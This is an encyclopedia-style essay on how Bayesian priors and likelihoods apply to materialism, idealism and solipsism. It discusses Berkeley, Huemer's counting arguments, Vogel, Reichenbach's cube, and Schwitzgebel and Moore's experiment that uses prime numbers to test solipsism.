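# Probabilities for idealism, materialism and solipsism

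## The three hypotheses and how a probability for them is calculated

Materialism, idealism and solipsism are rival metaphysical views about what exists and what it is made of. A materialist holds that everything is physical or wholly depends on the physical. An idealist holds that reality is fundamentally mental. A solipsist holds that only their own mind exists. Philosophers have mostly tried to prove or refute these views. Fewer have treated them as hypotheses that a person can be more or less confident in, and asked what probability, if any, each should have.

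Someone can work out idealism, materialism and solipsism in enough detail that all three lead her to expect exactly the same experiences. Further observation then cannot help her choose between them, so their probabilities have to be based on something else.

### What each view claims

Materialism is also called "physicalism", a word that Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, introduced into philosophy in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), many philosophers now use the two words interchangeably. An ancient statement of the view, attributed to Democritus, is "all is atoms and the void". Materialists since Newton have had to modify that statement, because gravity is neither an atom nor a void.

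Modern materialists often start from a comparison by the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots can be symmetrical, but its symmetry can't change unless a dot changes. In the same way, materialists hold that nobody's thoughts and no country's laws could have been different without some physical difference. More precisely, they hold that any possible world that is a physical duplicate of ours is a duplicate of it in every respect. A materialist can therefore agree that pains and law courts exist. The claim about duplicates is probably too weak to define materialism, since a dualist who thought that matter necessitates a distinct realm of mind could accept it too, which is why the definition above includes the words "wholly depends".

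David Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, defines idealism as the thesis that the universe is fundamentally mental, replacing "physical" with "mental" in the definition of physicalism. The classic statement of idealism is *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), by the Irish philosopher George Berkeley. When Berkeley says that his writing table exists, he means that he sees and feels it, or would if he were in his study, or that some other spirit perceives it. He can make no sense of a table existing apart from all perception, and he concludes that the only substances are minds.

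Berkeley noticed that he cannot choose what he will see when he opens his eyes in daylight, and inferred that some other will produces his sensations. Because they come in a regular order, he took that will to belong to a mind far more powerful than any human one. For him, the laws of nature are the settled rules by which this mind excites sensations in the rest of us. He did not think that the table vanishes when he leaves the room, and he adds later in the same treatise that when he shuts his eyes, the things he saw may still exist in another mind. Berkeley therefore accepts that stones and trees exist. McIntosh argues in *Idealism and Common Sense* that if Berkeley were right, they would be exactly as they seem to us, and hard stones would still be hard. According to McIntosh, Berkeley rejects only something underneath their sensible qualities that exists independently of perceivers. Samuel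 Johnson famously kicked a large stone to refute Berkeley, but Berkeley had not denied that the stone existed or that it was hard.

Other idealists differ considerably from Berkeley. According to what Chalmers calls realist idealism, the physical world exists independently of our observations, and its inner nature is experience. Under this view, each fundamental particle might be a tiny subject, or the whole cosmos might be one mind. Idealism therefore includes several views, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

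Solipsism here means the radical version that Schwitzgebel and Moore set out to refute in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*. On this view, nothing exists except my own stream of conscious experience. There are no tables, planets or other people, and my mind has no unconscious part. The hypothesis has to be stated using the word "my", so each person who considers it considers a slightly different hypothesis. A broader solipsism would add only the unconscious part of my mind. Neither version implies that I control what I experience. Schwitzgebel and Moore describe willing a queen of clubs from the pack and getting the ten of diamonds. This is compatible with solipsism, since a stream of experience may contain patterns and surprises that nobody chose.

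Christian Wolff, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who seems to have been the first to use "idealism" as a classifying term, treated solipsism as a kind of idealism. He divided idealists into "egoists", who accept only themselves as real, and "pluralists", who accept more than one mind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Idealism*, 2015). The classification is sensible, but the probabilities of several hypotheses can be added together only if no two of the hypotheses can both be true. In this calculation, "idealism" therefore has to mean that reality is mental *and* contains more than my own stream of experience.

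Sceptical hypotheses are different again, since on them my experience is just as it is but the world is not roughly as it appears. *Scepticism and Possibilities* describes the two standard ones. In one, I am a disembodied soul in an immaterial world, and a demon makes me hallucinate my whole life. In the other, I am a brain in a vat, and a computer feeds the hallucination to my neurons. The illusion is perfect in both, so I could not detect it. Materialism could be true in the second story, because the brain and the computer are both physical objects. The demon story has minds and no matter, which makes it a sort of idealism, though hardly Berkeley's, since he insisted that the sun he saw by day was the real sun and that nothing in nature had been taken away from him. Whether the world is as it appears is therefore a separate question from what it is made of, although solipsism answers both.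 Much of the literature on probability uses the brain in a vat, and the same arithmetic applies here.

Materialism, idealism and solipsism are not the only possibilities. Dualists hold that mind and matter are both fundamental. Panpsychists attribute consciousness to the basic constituents of the physical world, and some of them, but not all, are idealists. Neutral monists hold that mind and matter both derive from something that is neither. Chalmers closes his paper by calling materialism, dualism, idealism, neutral monism and "none of the above" all implausible, but he points out that each gets a boost in probability because one of them must be true.

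### Credence and Bayes's theorem

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bayes's theorem, which follows from the axioms of probability, relates a person's credence in a hypothesis before she takes some evidence into account, called the *prior*, to the credence she should have afterwards, called the *posterior*. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. This term often misleads people, because in ordinary English the "likelihood of materialism" would be the probability of materialism.

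For comparing two hypotheses the most convenient version of the theorem is the one in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of likelihoods

Or, with M for materialism, I for idealism and E for the evidence:

P(M | E) / P(I | E) = [P(M) / P(I)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | I)]

Here P(M | E) means the probability of M given E. The evidence affects the comparison between hypotheses only through the ratio of likelihoods in this equation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*.

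A coin example shows how much that ratio can change the odds. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and Anna thinks it is 100 times more likely to be fair. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads on any toss, so each head doubles the odds in favour of "two-headed". Anna's odds start at 1 to 100 and reach about 10 to 1 after ten heads in a row. Ben starts at 1 to 10,000. After twenty heads, his odds are about 105 to 1 and Anna's are above 10,000 to 1, so both are nearly certain that the coin is two-headed, though their odds still differ.

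This is an instance of a general convergence theorem in *Inductive Logic*. As evidence accumulates, the posteriors of false hypotheses will very probably approach 0, while that of the true one may approach 1. Results of this kind are a large part of why people who use Bayes's theorem in science don't need to worry much about priors. If two researchers start out with different opinions, the data will resolve their disagreement.

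Priors in science also have a basis. A doctor weighing two diagnoses can ask how common each disorder is among patients like this one, draw on background knowledge about causes, and judge how simple or contrived each hypothesis is. There are no comparable frequencies for materialism and idealism, because nobody has a population of universes in which to count the material ones. And if the evidence E includes everything a person has ever experienced, that person has no other observations on which to base a prior.

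### Hypotheses that predict the same experiences

Two hypotheses are *empirically equivalent* when they give every possible course of experience the same likelihood. Schupbach (2018), reviewing Tomoji Shogenji's *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism*, applies this condition to the natural world and the brain in a vat. A person should expect any possible piece of evidence to exactly the same degree whichever hypothesis is true. This includes future evidence, because if two hypotheses agreed about everything up to today but differed about tomorrow, tomorrow's evidence could favor one over the other.

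Berkeley came close to this idea in 1710. He wrote that everyone grants that people in dreams and "phrensies" have sensations when no bodies resembling them are present. He concluded that sensations might always arise without such bodies, in the same order as now. He then asked his reader to suppose a mind that has, without any external bodies, the same sensations as the reader, in the same order and equally vivid. That mind would have every reason the reader has to believe in bodies.

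This argument doesn't establish equal likelihoods, because it shows only that the same experiences could occur with or without matter, not that they are equally probable in both cases. A fair coin and a two-headed coin can both land heads a hundred times in a row, but that result is still overwhelming evidence for the two-headed coin.

The three hypotheses are strictly equivalent only if someone builds the equivalence into them. The bare statement that everything is physical gives no particular probability to my seeing a table now, since a universe of cold gas with nobody in it would also be entirely physical. The bare statement that everything is mental gives none either. The materialist has to add the laws of physics and some account of which brain states go with which experiences. The idealist can then add that the cosmic or divine mind produces the same experiences, with the same probabilities,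 as there would be if the materialist's physics were true. Berkeley's account of the laws of nature is already close to this. A solipsist can likewise add that her stream of experience runs as if such a physical world existed. Schwitzgebel and Moore think a solipsism insulated in this way is a defective hypothesis by ordinary scientific standards, but they do not dispute that a solipsist can formulate it.

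Suppose a person gives materialism a prior of 0.6, idealism 0.3 and solipsism 0.1, and that some stretch of experience has a likelihood of 0.02 under each hypothesis. She multiplies each prior by the likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.02, so that the results add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.6 |
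| Idealism | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| Solipsism | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Her final probabilities are the same as her initial ones. The figure 0.02 doesn't affect the result, because the likelihood is the same for each hypothesis and cancels out. A realistic likelihood for a whole life's experience, in all its detail, would be extremely small, but the last column would be the same. Next year's experience won't change her probabilities either, since it also multiplies the odds by exactly 1.

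A second person who starts at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 will likewise finish at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The first regards materialism as six times as probable as solipsism; the second regards solipsism as six times as probable as materialism. However long they live, and even if they see all the same things, they never come any closer. The convergence theorem does not help them, because it relies on likelihoods that differ. (There is something comic about a disagreement over solipsism between two people, one of whom does not exist if the other is right. The example works just as well as a choice between two starting points for a single thinker.)

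If the likelihood on solipsism were 0.001 instead of 0.02, with the other two unchanged, the second person's credence in solipsism would fall from 0.6 to about 0.07, and the first person's from 0.1 to under 0.01. They would still disagree about materialism and idealism as before, because those two would still have the same likelihood. The deadlock lasts only if the likelihoods are exactly equal, since even a small difference, repeated over enough independent pieces of evidence, would eventually outweigh any priors short of certainty.

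The numbers in the table add up to 1 only because it leaves out dualism and other views. The 0.6 is the probability of materialism *given that one of the three listed views is true*. Someone who puts half of her confidence in views outside the list has to halve every figure, which lowers materialism to 0.3. In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a hypothesis's posterior calculated over a list of rivals is only an upper limit on its overall posterior.

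### The underdetermination argument

With these pieces in hand, the case against giving the three views any particular probabilities runs as follows.

1. Materialism, idealism and solipsism give every possible course of experience the same likelihood.
2. If several hypotheses give an experience the same likelihood, having that experience leaves the odds between them unchanged.
3. So no course of experience changes the odds between materialism, idealism and solipsism.
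4. Apart from experience that changes the odds, nothing gives anyone a reason to prefer one set of odds to another.
5. So nobody has a reason to prefer one set of odds to another.

Schupbach reports that Shogenji insists the sceptic argues for neither the brain in the vat nor the natural world, and holds only that there is no good reason to assent to either. The conclusion is therefore not that solipsism is true or even likely. For the same reason, Shogenji thinks that a favourable prior for the natural world is an inadequate reply. The real competitor of "materialism" is the non-committal "materialism or solipsism", which is more probable (0.7 against 0.6, with the first person's numbers).

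The natural answer is that both statements might be probable enough to believe. If belief requires a credence above, say, 0.55, she may believe materialism at 0.6 even though the vaguer statement is safer. Shogenji replies that thresholds also permit unwelcome beliefs. Someone whose credence in solipsism is 0.1 should give 0.85 to "either solipsism is true or this fair die will not land on one", and the same to the matching statements about two through six. Each statement passes the threshold, yet the six together entail solipsism, since the die has to land on some number. This is a real difficulty for any rule that turns credences into beliefs. But it doesn't affect the credences themselves, so a person can ask how probable materialism is without first deciding how probable it must be for her to believe it.

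The second premise is just Bayes's theorem, and few would reject it. Critics usually attack premise 1. Perhaps an orderly stream of experience is more likely if something outside it keeps it in order, or perhaps a test could distinguish solipsism from its rivals. The existence of any experience at all might count against materialism. Each of these would make the likelihoods differ. But such arguments apply only to versions of the hypotheses that nobody has adjusted to give the evidence the same likelihood. The solipsist can remove a difference in likelihood by adding the "as if" clause, and her opponent must then argue that solipsism with the clause has a lower prior probability.

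Much therefore depends on premise 4. Berkeley anticipated the objection that, even if sensations could occur without bodies, bodies are still probable because they make the sensations easier to explain. He replied that they do not, since the materialists themselves admit they cannot comprehend how a body could act on a mind. Two centuries later, Bertrand Russell still appealed to explanatory simplicity. In a 1912 passage that Schwitzgebel and Moore quote, he conceded that all of life might be a dream, but called this "a less simple hypothesis" than the common-sense one. Others have appealed to symmetry between the hypotheses, using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another.

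Premise 4 also conflicts with ordinary induction. *Skepticism and Wacky Priors* (2008), a philosophical blog post, illustrates this with two hypotheses: that history up to now is followed by the sun rising tomorrow, and that the same history is followed by the sun not rising. Everything anyone has observed fits both equally well. If sunrise is nevertheless more probable, as it surely is, then it was already more probable, given that history, before anyone looked. Anyone who expects the sun to rise therefore accepts that some priors are better than others, so premise 4 cannot be right as it stands. It is less clear how far this helps against the solipsist, because she can also use induction to expect that tomorrow's experiences will resemble today's, without believing in anything behind them. Good priors about sunrises do not automatically bring good priors about matter, and the blog post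 offers only a "hope" that coherence, simplicity and similar considerations will supply them.

A more radical reply is that the argument lacks the three distinct hypotheses it needs. Some philosophers would say that if two statements agree about every possible experience, no fact could make one true and the other false, so there are no odds to set between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on idealism associates Carnap and W. V. O. Quine with a similar position, that the question of whether our point of view corresponds to an independent reality is either meaningless or cannot be settled by theory.

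Or one can accept the conclusion. For Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, all probabilities express personal degrees of belief. Someone who shares their view may keep her probability of 0.6 as long as she doesn't claim that a person who assigns 0.1 has made an error. Someone who finds that too easy may give a range instead, or no number at all. In most sciences a wide range of priors does little harm, because strong evidence leads to a narrow range of posteriors. Here no evidence narrows the range, so a person who starts with a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for materialism will still have that range at the end of her life.

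## Whether solipsism predicts an orderly stream of experience

The underdetermination argument's first premise is that all three views give any experience the same likelihood. This doesn't seem to hold for plain solipsism, which puts no limit on what my stream of experience contains. Plain solipsism would be just as true if the stream were one long toothache or a patternless flicker of colours and noises. Actual experience is much more orderly than such a flicker. If few of the streams that solipsism allows are this orderly, then solipsism gives our experience a low likelihood, and any view that leads us to expect order becomes more probable relative to solipsism.

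### Russell's cat

Russell argued similarly in 1912, using the example of a cat that he sees, loses sight of for some hours, and then sees again, apparently hungry. If the cat did not exist in the interval, he found it odd that its appetite should have grown as fast as if it had. And if the cat is only a set of colour patches in his visual field, it cannot be hungry at all, since patches are "as incapable of hunger as a triangle is of playing football". He thought the solipsist could not explain the cat's behaviour. He added that when people seem to speak, it is very hard to suppose that there is no thought behind the words.

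Schwitzgebel and Moore share Russell's aim but don't find the cat convincing, because cats can also seem hungry in dreams, where nothing feels any hunger. Russell's answer was that science can more or less explain dreams if we assume a physical world. Schwitzgebel and Moore reply that the solipsist can similarly explain the cat as an imperfect projection of herself onto a world she imagines. This explanation is sketchy, but they think the current science of dreaming is too.

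Part of Russell's example assumes what he wants to prove. The solipsist denies that the cat is hungry, so she has no hunger to explain. It is harder for her to explain why images of a cat crying at its bowl tend to follow long gaps in her cat-experience rather than short ones. Similarly, a candle that she leaves burning in an empty room looks shorter when she comes back, by an amount that depends on how long she was away. According to radical solipsism, nothing to do with the candle existed in the meantime, not even an unconscious memory of it. Plain solipsism gave her no reason to expect a shorter candle rather than a longer one, a blue one or some other object, though she can add a law that candle-images shrink across gaps. Schwitzgebel and Moore use their own tests, with prime numbers, memory and chess, to look for cases that are even harder for her to accommodate.

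### Counting the possible streams

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, gives an explicit argument about likelihoods against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. He starts with a "broad" version, in which a computer feeds my brain some experiences or other. He compares this with the *real-world hypothesis*, that an external world, roughly as it appears to be, produces my experience.

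To show how rare order is, Huemer had a computer make 200 pictures by assigning a random colour, from 16.7 million, to every point of a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. They all looked like static, and so did a slide show of them at ten pictures a second. The number of possible pictures of this size has more than seven million digits. Some of these pictures are perfect photographs of the Eiffel Tower, but Huemer has no doubt that a person could watch randomly generated pictures for the rest of her life and see only noise. He thinks sequences of experience are similar. If every sequence the computer could produce is equally probable, the chance of a coherent one is practically zero.

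One objection is that any particular sequence of experiences is as improbable as any other, just as ten heads in a row from a fair coin has the same probability, 1 in 1,024, as any other exact sequence of ten tosses. Huemer accepts this, and also that the real-world hypothesis is no better at predicting details. A creature with reliable senses could have lived on Mars or been an octopus, and nothing in the hypothesis implies that Huemer should see a yellowish tablecloth. His argument relies only on broad features of experience, chiefly that we can easily interpret it as showing lasting objects. Almost all possible sequences lack that feature, and he argues that the real-world hypothesis leads us to expect it while the broad vat hypothesis does not.

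A defender of the vat might answer that the scientists choose the sequence, so we should count possible kinds of scientist instead. Huemer accepts this way of counting, but argues that few of the scientists' possible aims would lead them to simulate an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century. They might instead want to produce pleasure, the sensation of purple, or something funny. They would also need equipment that never lags and an enormous program in which nobody ever notices a bug. Huemer doesn't put a number on the result, but thinks that either way of counting strongly favours the real world.

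Both counts use the principle of indifference, which can give inconsistent answers. Suppose we know only that a 100-mile trip took between one and two hours. If we spread probability evenly over the possible times, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible speeds, from 50 to 100 miles per hour, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3, because the speed explains the time and not the reverse. He likewise thinks it is more correct to count scientists than sequences, because the scientists explain the sequence.

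That rule may help the solipsist. She has no scientists to appeal to, but she can suppose that her stream obeys laws of its own, which would explain the sequence. By Huemer's rule she should then count possible laws, and a much larger share of these will produce order, since any genuine law produces some. The figures suggested by the static therefore don't apply to her. But order is much easier to produce than a convincing world. An unbroken field of red is perfectly orderly, as is one note repeated for ever, and the laws for these streams look simpler than any law that would produce the experience of a cat. Solipsism with laws may therefore still give our sort of experience a low likelihood, although nobody can say how low.

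### Tailored hypotheses

The solipsist can also stipulate in her hypothesis that experience is orderly. A *tailored hypothesis* is one with clauses added so that it predicts exactly what its rival predicts. The "as if" clause in the previous section is an example of such an added clause.

Suppose, for illustration, that solipsism has a prior of 0.5 and allows a range of equally probable streams, one in a million of which is orderly in the way ours is. The likelihood of an orderly stream is then 0.000001. Adding "and the stream is orderly" to the hypothesis raises the likelihood to 1. But the new hypothesis is true only if solipsism is true *and* the stream is orderly, so its prior is 0.5 × 0.000001.

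| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of an orderly stream | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain solipsism | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Solipsism, "and the stream is orderly" | 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.0000005 |

The product is the same in both rows. If materialism has the other 0.5 and makes an orderly stream certain, which is a generous assumption, solipsism ends up with a probability of about one in a million, with or without the clause. The second hypothesis is the part of the first that is consistent with an orderly experience, so the two do not compete.

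In an exchange about Huemer's book *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why we shouldn't compare the real world with a simulation *of* the real world. Huemer answered that the added assumption raises the likelihood but lowers the prior by the same ratio "or more". (The prior would fall by more if the assumption included something unnecessary, for instance that the scientists were left-handed.) He admits that "they simulate the real world" may not sound very specific, but it means a simulation with no glitches or delays that would give it away, made by people who chose to depict a dull life in a society much less advanced than theirs.

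The solipsist can make the first premise of the underdetermination argument true by tailoring her hypothesis, but this limits the prior she can give it. If only one in a million solitary streams is orderly, even someone who was certain of solipsism before having any experience could give the orderly version a prior of only one in a million. The person in the previous section who gave 0.1 to a solipsism that included the "as if" clause is consistent only if she thinks a solitary stream would have at least a one-in-ten chance of running as if there were a physical world. That is a lot to expect, since solipsism without that clause includes nothing about physical worlds.

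Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, starts with hypotheses designed to entail all the evidence, so only their priors can differ. Huemer starts with broad versions of the hypotheses, so the difference appears in their likelihoods. If both assign the same probabilities to the same possibilities, they must reach the same result.

Huemer needs one assumption about priors, which is that the broad vat hypothesis doesn't have a vastly higher prior than the real-world hypothesis. He argues for this on the grounds that the two are about equally simple and general, though he says he has very little idea what the prior of the real-world hypothesis is. A solipsist may think her hypothesis deserves a higher prior than the vat theorist's, since she believes in only one stream of experience. With the numbers above, her prior odds would have to favour solipsism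 over materialism by a million to one for the two to end up equally probable.

### Whether materialism does any better

The assumption that materialism makes an orderly stream certain was generous, because bare materialism allows countless worlds in which matter follows no stable pattern. Huemer concedes that if physical properties were scattered at random through space and time, a person who perceived them accurately would see what looked like meaningless noise. If only one in a million of the worlds materialism allows has stable laws and people in it, materialism's 0.5 also shrinks to 0.0000005, and the two views are equally probable again.

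Huemer responds by adding lasting objects and consistent laws to the real-world hypothesis. The vat theorist can't object, because her hypothesis also needs lasting objects (a brain, a vat and a computer), and they must obey laws to produce any experience. With this shared assumption, the real-world hypothesis leads us to expect coherent experience, since we would be perceiving the lasting objects. The vat hypothesis still doesn't, because the brain's experiences don't correspond to the objects around it.

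This works well against the vat and badly against solipsism. The solipsist has no brain, vat or computer, so she has no need for physical laws and doesn't share the cost of assuming them. The comparison she cares about is between these two probabilities:

P(stable laws, and perceivers with orderly experience | materialism)

P(a stream as orderly as ours | solipsism)

No one has a good estimate of either. The materialist can point out that chaotic matter would not form brains, so anyone who has experiences in a material world will probably have fairly orderly ones. Solipsism guarantees a stream of experience, but not an orderly one. This difference helps the materialist if both sides take the existence of experience for granted. If the existence of experience is part of the evidence, the materialist must also include the improbability of a world with brains in it, which in the example brings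 the probability back to one in a million.

The materialist has a better reply, which is that her laws cover a wide range of things. The same chemistry shortens the candle in the empty room and the candle on the dinner table, and it plays a large part in the cat's appetite. The solipsist needs either one law for candle-images, another for cat-images, and so on, or a single law that her stream of experience runs as if the materialist's physics were true. That single law is short only because it refers to all of physics and to an account of which brain states go with which experiences. The solipsist therefore has to assume at least as much about laws as the materialist does, and avoids assuming only the objects.

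The orderliness of experience is strong evidence against plain solipsism when the alternative is a materialism that already includes stable laws. It is much weaker evidence, perhaps none, when the alternative is bare materialism, which doesn't include such laws.

### Vogel's sphere

The epistemologist Jonathan Vogel argues that materialists can explain some of the order by geometry, without any special law. In a passage that Schwitzgebel and Moore quote approvingly, he writes that "the fact that something is spherical explains why it behaves like a sphere". If something that isn't a sphere behaves like one, we need a longer explanation.

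*Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan 2018) sets out Vogel's argument in detail. Vogel considers a sceptical hypothesis that replaces each real object with a computer file. Where wind from a window would move a sheet of paper, a "wind" file activates a "paper motion" file, and the files cause the same experiences as the wind and the paper would have caused. The causal structure is the same in both cases. But Vogel takes it to be a necessary truth about space that two real objects cannot occupy the same place at the same time. A file has only a pseudo-location, such as a magnetic property of the disc, and nothing prevents two files from sharing one. The sceptic must add a rule that they never do. Vogel thinks the sceptic's explanation is worse because it needs this additional rule to explain the same data.

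Hasan raises two problems. The first is that exclusion may not be necessary, because objects made of particles may keep each other out only through the forces between them. Vogel's better example is the triangle inequality, which says that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. The second, more damaging problem is that a demon who imagines a detailed three-dimensional world, and whose ideas cause my experiences, must imagine it in accordance with geometry. Every necessity in the real world therefore has a counterpart in the demon's thoughts. Kevin McCain has replied that the demon must still choose this plan and stick to it. Hasan answers that the real-world hypothesis also needs a particular spatial arrangement that stays stable, which no one is obliged to assume either.

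Gifford (2013), in *Skepticism and Elegance*, objects that Vogel ignores the gap between an object having a property and appearing to have it. A ball's being spherical may explain how it rolls, but to explain why it *looks* round to somebody, the materialist has to add links between matter and experience that don't follow from geometry.

Hasan's own argument concerns perspective. A flat disc looks like an ellipse from most angles, and like a circle or a line from only a few. From a moving train, nearby bushes rush past while a barn near the horizon hardly seems to move. In the real world, projection alone connects an object to all its views. Hasan thinks the computer hypothesis would have to connect each view to its object separately. This seems too quick, since any video game calculates all the views of a scene with the same few formulas. His case against the demon is more plausible. If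 the demon intends to deceive me, that intention is an extra element with no counterpart in the real world. Without that intention, nothing explains why I see only my surroundings and not the atoms and distant galaxies the demon also imagines, whereas in the real world I see only what affects my eyes.

The argument seems to work better against solipsism than against the demon, because the solipsist has no disc, no file, and nobody who imagines a disc. Geometry constrains shapes in space, but it allows an elliptical image to be followed by the image of a square. The solipsist therefore has to add a law that successive images always fit together as views of one stable scene. She can state this law compactly, but plain solipsism gives no reason to expect it.

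### Reichenbach's cube

Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, approached the same question through the causes of matching events. He imagined all of humanity living inside a huge cube with walls of white, translucent cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A "friendly ghost" has arranged mirrors so that each bird casts a second shadow on a side wall. Nobody inside can see or hear the birds themselves.

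For a long time the inhabitants notice only dark spots moving about. Then a scientist, whom Reichenbach calls a Copernicus, discovers that the spots come in pairs whose movements correspond. He infers that one unseen thing outside the cube causes both spots in a pair. *Points of Convergence between Logical Empiricism and Inductive Metaphysics* (Seide 2021) describes this as an inference to the best explanation. Reichenbach then applies the same reasoning to perception. He argues that our sense impressions are effects of physical things, as the shadows are effects of the birds, so the things exist independently of the impressions.

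Suppose two shadows each have a probability of 1/2 of flapping their wings in any given second. If the shadows are independent, the probability that they match for twenty seconds in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. If one bird casts both, they are practically certain to match, so twenty seconds of matching is strong evidence against coincidence.

Another alternative, besides coincidence, is that the shadow on the ceiling causes the one on the wall by some influence that passes through the cube, which would make agreement just as certain. Reichenbach answered that whenever the inhabitants have found matching shadows inside the cube, they have also found a third body casting them. That isn't always so, because light from one screen can fall on another and produce a matching image there. His answer also doesn't help in our own case, since nobody has ever compared her experiences with the things supposed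 to cause them.

Herbert Feigl made a related objection, which Seide quotes. Reichenbach understood probability as long-run frequency, so to say that inferences from impressions to objects are probably correct, he would need to know how often they had succeeded, and nobody can check that. One might assign priors to the hypotheses instead. *On Reichenbach's Argument for Scientific Realism* (Psillos 2011) separates the inference to unobservable things, such as the birds, from its extension to the whole external world. According to Seide, Psillos thinks that comparing the priors already requires a realist framework, so the extension can't prove realism.

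The philosopher Elliott Sober is more sympathetic. He reads Reichenbach as starting with an argument from likelihoods and then switching to one that depends on priors, and he tries to strengthen the second by asking what happens when someone intervenes. Sober imagines sitting on a beach, where the sight of breaking waves goes together with the sound of crashing. The sound continues when he shuts his eyes, and the sight continues when he blocks his ears, so neither is causing the other. Presumably something else causes both. A solipsist might suggest that the cause is his intention to go to the beach, but the sight and sound match more closely than that intention could explain. Sober challenges the solipsist to find a better common cause within experience, and doubts that she can.

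Schwitzgebel thinks the solipsist can explain the order in her experience. The first beach-like experience might cause the later ones, or each might cause the next. While his eyes are shut, each sound causes the next, and would also cause a matching sight if he opened them. When he shuts out both sight and sound, his opinion that he will soon see and hear waves again links the earlier experiences to the later ones. This last step looks weak. When he opens his eyes and unblocks his ears together, the first wave he sees matches the first crash he hears, but an opinion about beaches in general doesn't determine whether a wave is breaking at that moment. The solipsist can add a law that first sights match first sounds, but then she is again tailoring her theory to the experience.

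We also can't safely assume that every correlation has a common cause. In Sober's counterexample, which Bradley repeats, the price of bread in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both been rising for centuries. Bradley proposes only that hypotheses with a common cause deserve higher priors, because they posit fewer things. On this view, the cube gives us a reason to favor the hypothesis of an external world, but a weaker reason than Reichenbach wanted.

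### Idealism with stable laws

Most of this causes the idealist little trouble, but one of Huemer's arguments seems at first to threaten Berkeley. Huemer imagines a philosopher in 1787 who rejects Newton's theory of gravity and proposes that God moves the planets directly, choosing paths that fit the known laws of their orbits. God could have chosen any other paths, or changed the rules at any time, so the proposal gives the observed orbits a likelihood of about zero. An idealist whose God might cause any sensations at all has the same problem.

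Berkeley has to assume that God acts by settled rules, just as the materialist has to assume that matter obeys laws, and the evidence gives no obvious reason to think Berkeley's assumption is less probable. His view might even do slightly better, if a good and wise God would be likely to prefer order. Huemer allows theists this kind of reply, but warns that it makes the world's evils harder to explain. The realist idealist, who thinks that physical things have an inner nature of experience, can adopt the materialist's physics unchanged. Particles still obey the same equations and discs still project the same ellipses, so orderly experience is equally likely on her view, provided that she connects the physics to human experience in the same way. Hasan would still lower the probability of Berkeley's view because it assumes that God intends to influence our experiences, but that reduction is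 modest compared with one in a million.

Idealism of this kind therefore shares whatever advantage materialism has over solipsism. The candle can keep burning in the empty room because another mind perceives it, or because the candle itself consists of experience. In Reichenbach's cube, the matching shadows give the scientist reason to believe that something outside casts them. He can also work out a good deal about how it moves, but the shadows would match equally well whether the birds outside were made of matter or mind.

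## An experiment designed to test solipsism

Russell's cat and the candle in the empty room come from ordinary life, so a solipsist can explain them afterward with whatever laws fit. Schwitzgebel and Moore wanted tests that would require her to state her predictions beforehand. In 2012 they ran three in one uninterrupted session, with Schwitzgebel as the subject. Moore, his graduate student, was the apparent assistant, whom the paper calls "seeming-Alan" because Schwitzgebel could not assume that he existed.

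In each test, Schwitzgebel looks for something that outperforms his own conscious mind, first at arithmetic, then at remembering and finally at chess. He reasons that if his stream of experience is all there is, nothing should beat him at any of these.

### What a solipsist may assume

Schwitzgebel assumes that he can know by introspection what he is experiencing. He trusts his memories of the session, but none from before it. He uses his existing concepts and ordinary scientific reasoning, including induction, without assuming that they apply to anything outside his experience. He can therefore go over the words of a speech he seems to know without believing that anybody ever gave it. He also calculated the statistics by hand.

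He admits that he could have relied on memories of being outwitted, and that these were probably good evidence already. But memory is selective, and starting afresh concedes more to the solipsist. These rules don't answer the suspicion that the world began two seconds ago or that arithmetic changes from minute to minute, and the paper doesn't try to. A solipsist need not share those doubts.

### Prime numbers

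For the first test, an apparent Excel spreadsheet produced twenty numbers between 1000 and 4000, none of them divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Schwitzgebel guessed whether each number was prime, taking about two seconds per number. The spreadsheet then marked each one "prime" or "nonprime", and he checked all twenty by hand.

His calculations agreed with the spreadsheet in 19 cases out of 20 and with his guesses in only 11, about what he would have got by tossing a coin. If the guesses and the spreadsheet were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (p < .02). With Roman numerals, the scores were 19 and 13, with a p-value of about .05. He later found that he had made one mistake in a long division and another in converting a Roman numeral, so the spreadsheet had been even more accurate than he thought.

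A solipsist can accept simple laws that connect one experience directly to another. For example, when I seem to move my eyes left, the scene shifts right, and things that look round usually feel round. It is harder to find such a law for the spreadsheet's answers. The numerals 1867 and 3023 look no more alike than 1867 and 1387, yet the first two are prime and 1387 is 19 × 73. MMCCCXXXIII is also prime and looks like none of them. Only an arithmetical property connects the right answers, and Schwitzgebel did not have that property in mind when the answers appeared. Schwitzgebel and Moore think that a law linking this property directly to the word "prime" would be too complex or arbitrary to be fundamental.

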